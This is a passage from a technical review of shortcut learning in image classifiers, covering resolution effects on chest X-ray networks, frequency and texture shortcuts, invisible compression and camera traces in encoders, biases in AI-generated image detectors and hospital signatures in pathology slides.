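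The 256-pixel network still had an AUC of 0.761 for nodules. Wollek and colleagues conclude that a network has to learn spurious features when the resolution is too low to show a finding. The 256-pixel network could, for instance, be responding to other signs of illness that often accompany nodules.

But part of this result follows from the coarseness of the heat maps. The last feature map of a DenseNet-121 is 32 times smaller than the image in each direction, so a 128-pixel image produces a grid of 4 by 4 cells. One cell covers 6.25% of the image, about 12 times the area of an average nodule box. Even a box around one perfectly placed cell would have an intersection over union of only 0.08. At 256 pixels, a highlighted region could pass only if it covered three cells or fewer. Wollek and colleagues acknowledge that large boxes score poorly on this measure, but when they inspected the maps,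 they also saw the low-resolution networks highlight the wrong places.

The heart results are another reason for caution. The network located 27 of 28 enlarged hearts at 256 pixels but only 15 at 1,024, although its AUC was almost the same. Wollek and colleagues explain that the high-resolution network responded to the heart but highlighted only part of it. This is reasonable, but if poor overlap does not indicate a shortcut for hearts, it is weak evidence of one for nodules.

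A network can also locate some nodules in small images. In *CLARiTy*, Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) trained a vision transformer on NIH X-rays at 224 pixels. It located 15.4% of the nodules with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, a much stricter standard, while no method they compared it with exceeded 1.3%. The average across eight findings was 30.3% at 224 pixels and 29.5% at 512.

Statheros and colleagues trained their network with outlines of the lungs, heart and other regions, and used separate annotated images to adjust how it turned heat maps into boxes. Because of this extra help, the results do not show which parts of an X-ray an ordinary network would use, but they do show that a 224-pixel X-ray still contains enough information to find some nodules. Low resolution may therefore make a network more likely to rely on a shortcut without making the shortcut its only option.

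### Low-frequency shortcuts

A more direct way to measure reliance is to remove a cue and see how much accuracy falls. Şirin, Hou and colleagues did this at several resolutions in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), using images where the evidence is mostly fine texture, including ground surfaces, fabrics and microscope images of colorectal tissue.

Their method uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns ranging from slow changes to fast ones. The lowest component is the average value of each colour channel. The researchers grouped the patterns by frequency, set chosen groups to zero and converted the result back into an ordinary image. They used this in two ways:

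- To find out which frequencies a network could do without, they removed groups from both the training and test images and trained a new network each time.
- To find out which frequencies a trained network depended on, they removed one group at a time from the test images alone. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the group's contribution.

A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images based most of its decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies. Yet removing low frequencies before training raised accuracy by up to 10%. On colorectal tissue, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. The finer patterns were therefore better evidence, but the network did not make full use of them when the coarse ones were available. This resembles the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in artificial data. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

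Şirin and colleagues define a low-frequency shortcut by two results: contributions are concentrated in the lowest frequencies, and removing those frequencies improves accuracy. The definition does not require a correlation that changes between datasets, but they also tested the networks on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. The tests showed that the networks had relied on coarse patterns that fog could disrupt. Accuracy on the texture tasks fell by as much as 70%, and training without the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

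The researchers then trained networks on smaller versions of the terrain and tissue images. The lowest component contributed more at each step down:

| Image width in pixels | 224 | 112 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground terrain | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Colorectal tissue | 24% | 33% | 35% |

Ordinary downsampling removes fine texture but hardly changes an image's average colour. The coarse cue therefore stayed much the same while the alternatives became weaker, and the networks relied on it more. This is good evidence that low resolution can increase reliance on a cue that survives downsampling.

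The experiment is weaker evidence about spurious cues, because average colour can be a legitimate sign of grass or of a particular tissue. Removing the colour from a test image also produces a picture unlike any in training, which could by itself lower accuracy. Because the cue was present at every resolution, the experiment could not show whether larger images introduce new shortcuts.

An experiment by Park and colleagues also suggests that a poorer view of the object doesn't protect against reliance on a spurious cue that remains visible. The experiment used frozen features and a training texture that always matched the class. Degrading the training images lowered the classifier's accuracy from 11.4% to 5.6% on objects with a conflicting texture, and from 35.6% to 12.9% on test images without the texture. When the object and texture conflicted, the share of images classified by texture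 fell from 85.5% to 77.3%, so the degraded images seem to have harmed object recognition more than they increased reliance on the texture.

### Shortcuts in fine texture

Networks may first learn whichever frequencies separate the classes most easily, even fine ones that downsampling would remove. For *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built artificial images of 32 by 32 pixels from four frequency bands. One class contained only a single band, which made it easy to distinguish. A ResNet-18 learned that class first whether the band was the lowest or the highest.

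The researchers also looked for such preferences in photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased for each class. For each class, they then tested the network on images from all ten classes, filtered to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class. If the network still classified that class's images correctly but also assigned many images from other classes to it, they counted those frequencies as a shortcut.

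With the zebra filter, a ResNet-18 labelled 80% of zebra images and 12% of other images as zebras. It also classified a person in zebra-striped clothing as a zebra in an unfiltered photograph, with 99.8% confidence. A larger ResNet-50 relied less on this shortcut but learned one for airliners.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the analysis to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. They estimated that testing every frequency separately would take about 354 days, so they tested random combinations of larger patches of the frequency spectrum, kept the best and divided them into smaller patches. This search took about eight days.

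The most extreme case was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original images in this class, but 94% when the images kept only about 5% of their frequencies. The retained frequencies may describe the mesh, which is arguably the core feature of a window screen. A few frequencies can be enough to recognise a class without being spurious.

In tests on other datasets, classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with added noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse than other classes on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where textures differ. A texture can therefore be a reliable cue across many photographs and still fail when the style changes. These experiments show that networks can rely on fine patterns, but they did not vary the resolution, so they cannot show that more pixels make this reliance more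 likely.

### Object size and pixel count are different variables

Photographs of small objects also seem to encourage shortcuts, but an object can be small in two senses. It can occupy a small share of the image, or it can consist of few pixels. For a square image N pixels wide in which the object occupies a share s,

pixels on the object = s · N²

Downsampling an image and photographing the object from further away with the same camera both put fewer pixels on the object. Downsampling does this by reducing N, while moving the camera back reduces s and so gives the background a larger share of the image. The difference matters because Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on cues that cover more of the image. After downsampling, their circle would still have four times the area of their square.

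Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the object's share while holding the image at 224 by 224 pixels. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs using rectangular boxes and filled the gaps with software. They then resized each object to a width of 56, 84 or 112 pixels and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from a random photograph. The table shows the percentage of centred objects that two pretrained networks classified correctly:

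| Object width | Share of image | ConvNeXt, own background | ConvNeXt, random background | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 25% | 79.8 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 74.4 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 23.4 |
| 56 pixels | 6% | 59.6 | 20.2 | 45.8 | 11.8 |

Changing the background lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 12 points when the object was large and 39 when it was small. For ResNet-50, the drop was 17 points for large objects, 39 for medium ones and 34 for small ones. The drop was smaller for small objects than for medium ones partly because the network did poorly on the smallest objects even against their original background.

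An object's position mattered less than its size. Moving the smallest objects to the corner lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on random backgrounds from 20.2% to 15.0%. In a harder version of the test, Fatima and colleagues took the backgrounds from classes that a network could often identify without seeing the object, such as volleyball and gondola. ConvNeXt then classified 8.2% of small centred objects correctly and 1.0% of those in the corner.

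Every image had the same number of pixels, so image resolution cannot explain these differences. But shrinking the objects removed detail as well as reducing their share of the image. Retraining tests whether the remaining detail was enough to recognise them. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images for each combination of size, position and background. It then recognised 62.3% of the smallest centred objects on their own background and 54.6% on a random one, so the gap fell from 34 points to 8.

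More than half of the 56-pixel objects were therefore still recognisable without the background. Some of the original failure must have come from what the network had learned to rely on, although fine-tuning also got it used to the artificial look of pasted rectangles. Standard data augmentation, which varies the training images at random, was less helpful. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background from 7.0% to 4.5%.

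Raising the resolution of a chest X-ray adds detail to a nodule but leaves it at 0.53% of the image. If networks favour cues that cover a large area, the nodule remains at the same disadvantage. Cropping the image to the lungs would increase the nodule's share, even at the original resolution.

### The missing experiment

Only Şirin and colleagues measured reliance on a cue at several resolutions, and reliance on that cue fell as resolution rose. None of these studies shows that adding pixels makes a network use a shortcut it would not otherwise use, although the fine-texture results make this plausible. To test both possibilities, researchers would need to train networks on the same images, with the same planted cue, at several resolutions.

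Researchers could start with 1,024-pixel X-rays and add either faint shading across the whole image, which survives downsampling, or a fine noise pattern, which does not. The cue would match the diagnosis in 95% of training images and half of test images. The difference in accuracy between test images where the cue matches the diagnosis and those where it conflicts would measure the network's reliance on the cue. If both arguments are right, this difference should shrink for the shading and grow for the noise as resolution increases.

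A second set of networks could receive images that had been shrunk and then enlarged to 1,024 pixels. These images would lack fine detail but still suit the same filters, so the comparison would separate the effect of missing information from that of input size. Each condition would need several training runs, because AUC often differs by only 0.01 or 0.02 between resolutions in the X-ray studies.

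## Can a network use cues that no person can see?

A digital image contains traces of how it was made. Camera sensors, scanners and file formats all alter the pixel values, usually by too little for a person to notice. A network takes those values as input and can learn from any regularity in them.

Three findings about such traces are easy to confuse, and only the last, dependence, can make a signal a shortcut. A signal is present in an image if researchers can train a network to extract it. A model encodes the signal if a linear probe can recover it from features the model learned for another task. A model depends on the signal if its answers change when the signal changes and the content stays the same.

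### How a pattern gets into the pixels

In most digital cameras, each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points. The points also differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern on every picture. X-ray machines process the raw signal too, with contrast and sharpening settings that vary between manufacturers. One common way to sharpen an image exaggerates the difference between each pixel and its surroundings:

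sharpened = α · original + (1 − α) · blurred

With α = 2, a pixel of brightness 120 in an area that averages 110 becomes 130. This produces a thin halo along an edge.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns with different spatial frequencies. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40 and 32 becomes 30. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so the rounded strengths reveal the setting. JPEG can also store colour at half the width and height used for brightness, which is called chroma subsampling.

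Resizing creates regularities of its own. Enlarging a row of pixels by linear interpolation inserts the average of each neighbouring pair:

10, 14, 11, 17 → 10, 12, 14, 12.5, 11, 14, 17

Every second value is now exactly halfway between its neighbours, which would hardly ever happen throughout an unprocessed photograph. Shrinking an image leaves other patterns, which depend on the original size because it determines how many old pixels contribute to each new one.

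Such traces can become spurious cues when a dataset's classes come from different sources, as in DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset. Its positive and negative X-rays probably differed in overall contrast and sharpness. These differences can't be covered like a laterality marker because they affect the whole image.

### Race and diet in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC for identifying Black patients ranged from 0.980 to 0.992 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and from 0.955 to 0.983 when they tested each network on the other two collections. Networks also predicted race from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81, and from chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96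 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.90 on external data.

The researchers found no simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnostic labels reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with equal disease rates across racial groups had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits this pattern less well. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on, or disease may contribute more than the labels suggest.

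Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on filtered X-rays to find out which spatial frequencies contained information about race. Networks given only low frequencies still predicted race well until the images were extremely blurred. High frequencies alone were also enough, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The information was also spread over the image, and in most cases one ninth of the picture was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole.

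The researchers also varied the resolution, from a single pixel up to 320 by 320. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and higher. It was lower for smaller images, but networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4, where an image shows only a rough distribution of brightness, with no visible ribs or lung outline. Shrinking X-rays to the usual 224 by 224 pixels would therefore do almost nothing to hide the patient's race from a network.

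Gichoya and colleagues argue that the networks did not rely on differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the predictions held up across hospitals and on images from a single type of equipment. They also assumed that, in two of the collections, staff imaged patients the same way regardless of race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing the images did influence networks' predictions of race in two widely used chest X-ray datasets, partly because those settings were not distributed equally between racial groups in the original data. The settings explain only part of the result, and anatomical differences too subtle for the simple measurements to detect may account for some of the rest.

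The high AUCs and the filter tests don't show that a diagnostic network uses race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that it does, because earlier studies had found that such networks miss disease more often in some racial groups. But a network could also do worse for one group because of poorer labels or differences in disease severity. In Lotter's work, which comes closer to testing diagnosis, a calibration that corrected for acquisition differences without using demographic information reduced the gap in missed diagnoses. This suggests that image settings affect the diagnostic scores, whether or not the network represents race.

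A network can find a predictive signal in a medical image even when the prediction makes no medical sense. For *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained small networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The knee itself does not show whether someone likes beans, and the researchers traced the predictions to other variables that the images also revealed. A patient's background and the place where the X-ray was taken can both be related to diet. A network's success at predicting something surprising from a scan therefore does not, by itself, show that the body part contains the information.

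### Telling web collections apart by size

Something similar happens with ordinary photographs. In a task called "Name That Dataset", a network must identify which of several collections an image came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, used three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A ConvNeXt V2 network reached 84.2%. In an earlier study by Liu and He, expert human participants averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. People should have done better if the collections differed in what the photographs showed.

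Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected the original image sizes, which differ between the collections. They shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size again and subtracted one version from the other. The residual image contains only what changed. Networks trained on residuals identified the collection better than networks trained on the photographs did:

| Network | Photographs | Residuals | Shrunk to 112 pixels first |
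|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 88.5% | 70.9% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 89.4% | 68.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 88.9% | 71.6% |

The researchers interpret the residuals as pure traces of resizing. That seems too strong, because a residual also contains real edges and textures too fine for 224 pixels. The residual would be detailed for a large photograph and nearly blank for a thumbnail, so it may reveal the original size directly. The last column of the table is ambiguous for a similar reason. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 blurs the traces of the first resizing, but it also discards three quarters of the pixels.

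Their test with artificial images avoids this problem. They generated textures with no recognisable content and gave them to the networks trained on real photographs. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, ConvNeXt V2 assigned 808 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640, a common size in CC, it assigned 510 to CC. The networks had evidently learned something about size, even though every image had the same dimensions when it reached them.

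Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure how much the collections differ in content alone. They took features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and sorted the images into three clusters without using the names of the collections. The clusters matched the collections for 47% of images. They conclude that most of the separability found by trained classifiers is superficial. But clustering finds only the most prominent differences. In another experiment, a linear probe on DINOv2 features distinguished original images from artificially enlarged ones 76.6% of the time, while clustering did no better than chance. Clustering may therefore also miss real differences in content.

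### What image encoders retain

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which developers can reuse for many tasks. The usual tasks don't require the encoder to record how a photograph was compressed or which camera took it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders record this information anyway. They examined 47 encoders, some trained with ImageNet labels, some on images and captions, as CLIP was, and some on images alone.

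To test for processing traces, researchers mildly altered ImageNet photographs and trained a linear probe to identify the setting used from an encoder's features. They used six JPEG settings, with quality levels between 75 and 95, three degrees of sharpening and three sizes. With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe was more than 80% accurate for each type of processing, compared with 17% for guessing the JPEG setting and 33% for guessing the sharpening or size. The traces therefore survived the encoder's own resizing. Encoders trained on images alone generally retained the least.

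Camera settings are harder to study because they correlate with subject matter. A probe that appears to recognise a long lens might only be recognising the birds often photographed with one. One study used 356,459 photographs that came with camera records, and masked the central 95% of each image so that the encoders could no longer recognise the objects. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. With every caption-trained encoder, a probe could still identify which of nine companies made the camera more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. The probes did better without the mask, which suggests that content and camera are correlated.

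To test dependence, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the most similar training images. They changed only the processing of the images:

- In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image and all others had different processing.
- In the other, the training images of the wrong classes had the same processing as the test image and those of the correct class did not.

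Accuracy differed considerably between the two for some encoders, which shows that processing mattered to them. The difference was greatest with JPEG compression, and caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. When all the training images shared a treatment that differed from the test image's, accuracy hardly fell below the baseline, because the mismatch made every training image less similar to the test image by about the same amount. A standard robustness test, which alters only the test images, would therefore have missed the effect.

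The researchers found the same with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether the encoders could match each photo to the other one of the same scene. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the incorrect options came from a different type of camera than the photo being matched. When the incorrect options came from the same type, the success rate of one such encoder dropped below 85%, because it sometimes matched the photo to a different scene taken with the same type of camera.

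The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are extreme. In the compression test, they prepared a separate training set for each test image to make the processing as helpful or as misleading as possible. The results show that invisible traces affect which images the encoders treat as similar, but not how many errors this causes in ordinary use.

### Measuring and planting the correlation

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that encoders learn these traces because the traces help to predict what a picture shows. In a collection of web images with captions, for example, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers measured such associations with Cramér's V, which compares the number of images in each combination of categories with the number to expect if the two variables were unrelated.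 If O is the observed count and E the expected one, then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over all combinations

V = √( χ² / (n · (k − 1)) )

where n is the number of images and k is the number of categories of whichever variable has fewer. In Waterbirds, 56 waterbirds appear on land, whereas about 825 would if background and bird were unrelated. Over the four groups, χ² comes to about 3,606. With n = 4,795 and k = 2, V is 0.87.

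Stojnić and colleagues found very weak associations between JPEG settings and object classes, with a V of 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Part of each value would arise by chance, since even unrelated variables would give a V of about 0.03 with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, and about 0.04 for the full larger dataset. After correcting for this, the larger version would still have the higher value. Networks pretrained on it did encode more information about processing and cameras, and this information interfered more with their results. But the two groups of networks also differed in the amount of training data and, to some degree, in the training recipe.

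An experiment that deliberately added a correlation gives better evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour) and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. Because about 45 classes share each setting, a network could not classify images by compression alone, but it could use compression to rule out most of the other classes.

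They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and took three measurements. One was the network's ordinary classification accuracy, and another was the accuracy of a linear probe for each trace. The third, which they call distraction, summarises the two conditions of the nearest-neighbour test:

distraction = | accuracy when the correct class shares the trace − accuracy when the wrong classes share it |

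As the correlation grew, the probe identified JPEG settings more accurately and distraction increased. With a strong correlation, the network became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images that the researchers had recompressed in the same way as the training set. This pattern indicates that the network had learned a shortcut from changes that are hard to see. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original test images, however, and the natural correlation in ImageNet is weaker than any that caused such a loss.

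The probes also became better at identifying the degree of resizing, the camera maker and the aperture, none of which the researchers had manipulated. Learning to detect compression seems to make a network more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. Measurements at different layers support this. The JPEG setting was easy to recover from the early layers of every network. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the deeper layers discarded much of that information, but in one trained with a strong planted correlation, they kept it, along with information about resizing.

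When p was zero, the probe did little better than chance, and worse than it did for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that compression and class are correlated in the original images. The difference could also arise because giving every image a random JPEG setting is a form of data augmentation, which trains a network to ignore compression. Most of the original images have similar quality settings, so they would not have this effect even if compression and class were unrelated.

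The same alternative explanation applies to their experiment with generated images. They trained networks on Stable Diffusion images, all compressed with the same settings, and the networks were still sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing. They suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training images. That is plausible, but a network trained with only one compression setting may also be sensitive to others because it never learned to ignore the differences.

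The researchers repeated the test for camera settings, which they could not assign themselves, using Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web images with captions. About 40 million of its images had camera records, and software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. From these images the researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images. One was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. They chose images for the second to strengthen the association (0.396) and for the third to weaken it (0.166). These values are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet, because the number of categories is different.

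They trained a network on each subset with CLIP's method. Networks trained with the stronger association were consistently more distracted by the camera type, and those trained with the weaker one tended to be less distracted. Object recognition was best with the weaker association and worst with the stronger one. The probe results were less clear, so in this experiment the networks' dependence on camera type changed more consistently than their encoding of it. Part of the difference in recognition might be due to less variety within each combination of camera settings in the subset with the stronger association, which kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination.

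### Making encoders less sensitive

Encoders trained on images alone usually learn by matching copies of the same picture that have been altered in colour, blur and cropping. Ramos and colleagues suspected that these alterations make the encoders less sensitive to invisible traces. They trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The alterations greatly reduced both what the encoder retained about processing and processing's influence on its classifications. Their effect on camera settings was smaller and less consistent. Alterations cannot fully explain why some encoders are less sensitive, because SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, retains less about JPEG compression than its competitors although its developers did not use strong alterations.

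Stojnić and colleagues tested the same alterations on a ResNet-50, along with a method for encoders that already exist. It adds one linear layer after the frozen encoder and trains it against a probe. The probe learns to identify JPEG settings from the layer's output. The layer then changes so that the probe can no longer tell them apart, while keeping the features close to the originals. The researchers repeat the two steps ten times. For the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the results were:

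| | Probe: JPEG | Probe: camera maker | Distraction: JPEG | Distraction: camera type | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

The added layer was trained only against JPEG settings, yet it also reduced sensitivity to the camera, which is encouraging because nobody can list every invisible trace in advance. Even the two methods together did not remove the traces completely, since the probe still identified the JPEG setting more often than the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers say the methods preserve performance on other tasks, which was true of the large pretrained encoders they tested, but the ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points of accuracy with both methods. Its distraction scores were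 already small without treatment, so for a network like this one the benefit on ordinary images may not justify even that loss.

The case for treatment is stronger when images come from a new source. With altered training images, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Part of this gain may have nothing to do with invisible traces, because training on greyscale pictures should help a network recognise sketches, which usually have no colour. This objection doesn't apply to the added layer, which uses no greyscale images. The layer improved results on such test sets for many encoders, most of all for the most sensitive ones, but it sometimes made less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2 slightly worse.

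### Detectors of AI-generated images

In most tasks, a network should ignore invisible traces, but a detector of AI-generated images needs them because a good generated photograph may look exactly like a real one. It is difficult to make the detector learn the traces that a generator leaves rather than those of the file format.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found that in many public datasets for detecting generated images, the real images are JPEG files of various sizes, while the generated ones are PNG files, a lossless format, in a few fixed sizes. GenImage, one of the largest, takes its real images from ImageNet, mostly compressed at quality 96, and adds uncompressed images from eight generators. A detector could score well by labelling every compressed image as real.

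Compressing the generated test images did make the detectors label many of them as real, but compression may also have erased the generator's traces. The researchers therefore compressed real photographs that had never been JPEG files, where there was no such trace to erase. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise images from the generator Midjourney:

| Compression of real photographs | None | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
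|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled as real | 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

Compressing the photographs made the detector better at recognising them as real, which strongly suggests that it used compression as a cue for authenticity.

An image's original size also affected detection. Every image reached the detector at 224 by 224 pixels, but the detector tended to make more mistakes on real photographs whose original size was close to that of the generator's images. For instance, a detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN did well on real photographs except very small ones. This trend was absent for Stable Diffusion, whose images are about as large as most of the real photographs, so size was less useful for telling them apart.

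Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a Swin transformer. The old and new figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers compressed the generated test images for the new detectors. When detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on images from Wukong, the new one was about 7 points less accurate than the old one. Both generators produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, so the old detectors had probably been using size to recognise them.

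A detector may also fail on compressed images simply because compression destroys the evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, offer a way to tell this apart from a learned bias. If C(x) is the probability that a detector gives for image x being generated, and T is a change such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

A positive shift means that the change moves the detector's score towards "generated". If compression destroys evidence, the scores of real and generated images should both move towards 0.5, from opposite sides, so the two average shifts should roughly cancel out. If the detector has instead learned to associate compression with one class, both scores should move in the same direction. The researchers add the two average shifts, take the absolute value of the sum, and average it over several levels of compression, which gives a measure from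 0 to 2.

To illustrate it, they trained three versions of a small CLIP-based detector on 800 real and 800 generated images:

| Compression in training | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied at random in both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real images only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

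A conventional robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and records accuracy, gave similar results for the two biased detectors, even though compression pushed their scores in opposite directions. The researchers then audited six recent detectors for six kinds of bias from image processing, using two collections of matched real and generated images. Several were strongly affected. Someone could exploit this to pass off a generated image as real by making a change that nobody would notice.

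However, a high value does not prove that the training data were biased. A detector might respond only to the traces of a generator and classify everything else as real. Compression that erased those traces would move generated images towards "real" and leave real ones where they were, so the shifts would not cancel out. The measure shows that a change favours one class, but finding out why requires examining the training data or running a test on real photographs like the one by Grommelt and colleagues.

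Evidence that sensitivity to invisible traces is useful needs the same caution. Stojnić and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 networks trained with strong planted JPEG correlations detected generated images better than the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. They argue that attention to fine pixel patterns helps a network recognise both JPEG settings and generated images, which may also be why CLIP's features work well for detection. But they followed a test by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset, according to Grommelt and colleagues, contains real images saved as JPEG files and generated ones saved as PNG files. A network sensitive to JPEG settings would have an advantage on that dataset even if it could not detect any traces left by generators. Repeating the comparison with all images in the same format and size would show how much of the advantage remains.

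## What happens in gigapixel microscope slides?

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, which they stain and examine under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides, often at about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel. At that scale, a piece of tissue measuring 20 by 15 millimetres fills an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels:

80,000 × 60,000 = 4.8 billion pixels, or 14.4 gigabytes uncompressed

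Training needs far more memory than that, because a network must also keep the intermediate results of its layers. If the slide were shrunk to 224 pixels across, each pixel would span about 90 micrometres of tissue, which is wider than most cells. Developers therefore cut slides into patches. This slide would yield almost 96,000 patches of 224 by 224 pixels.

### From patches to one prediction

An encoder, usually a foundation model pretrained on patches from many slides, computes the features h_n of each patch x_n. A smaller network, the aggregator, combines them into a description z of the whole slide, and a final classifier predicts the diagnosis from it:

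h_n = encoder(x_n)

z = Σ a_n · h_n, summed over all patches

prediction = classifier(z)

In an attention-based aggregator, the weights a_n add up to 1 and depend on what the patches contain, so the network can learn to give most of the weight to a few patches. Each slide has only one training label, which doesn't show which patches contain the tumour. This setup is called multiple instance learning. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* used a similar arrangement to compare 19 encoders on 31 prediction tasks.

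Averaging patches can weaken signs of disease more than traces of the hospital. If a small tumour fills 10 of 10,000 patches, a plain average reduces its contribution to a thousandth. A purple tint from the stain is in every patch, so averaging does not weaken it. Attention can restore the tumour's influence, but only if the network learns to find the right patches.

Hospital differences can enter before or during the computation. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, describe the physical causes, which make up the first three rows here:

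| Step | How the hospital can affect it |
|---|---|
| Preserving the tissue | Freezing and formalin leave different artefacts |
| Staining | The dye recipe and timing change colour and intensity |
| Scanning and saving | Calibration, magnification and compression vary |
| Cutting into patches | Every patch inherits the traces |
| Encoding | The encoder may record the traces along with the tissue |
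| Combining | Training may link the traces to the slide's label |

Some of these differences are easy to see, unlike most of the camera and compression traces in photographs. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched patches from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, in which the Utrecht patches are markedly more purple than the Nijmegen ones. Patients also differ between hospitals, so some of the differences between their slides may be biological.

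### Keeping hospitals apart in the cancer archive

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of tumour slides from many hospitals. Researchers have trained networks on it to predict survival, mutations and other properties, often without testing them on slides from elsewhere. Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify which site had submitted a slide. For six types of cancer, its average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients cannot explain most of the first network's performance.

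Colour normalisation, which adjusts images to a common range of colours, lowered the AUC only modestly, and the average stayed above 0.85 with every method the researchers tried. The traces don't depend on the finest detail. When the researchers shrank slides to 5 micrometres per pixel and measured average colours and simple textures, every measure still varied between sites.

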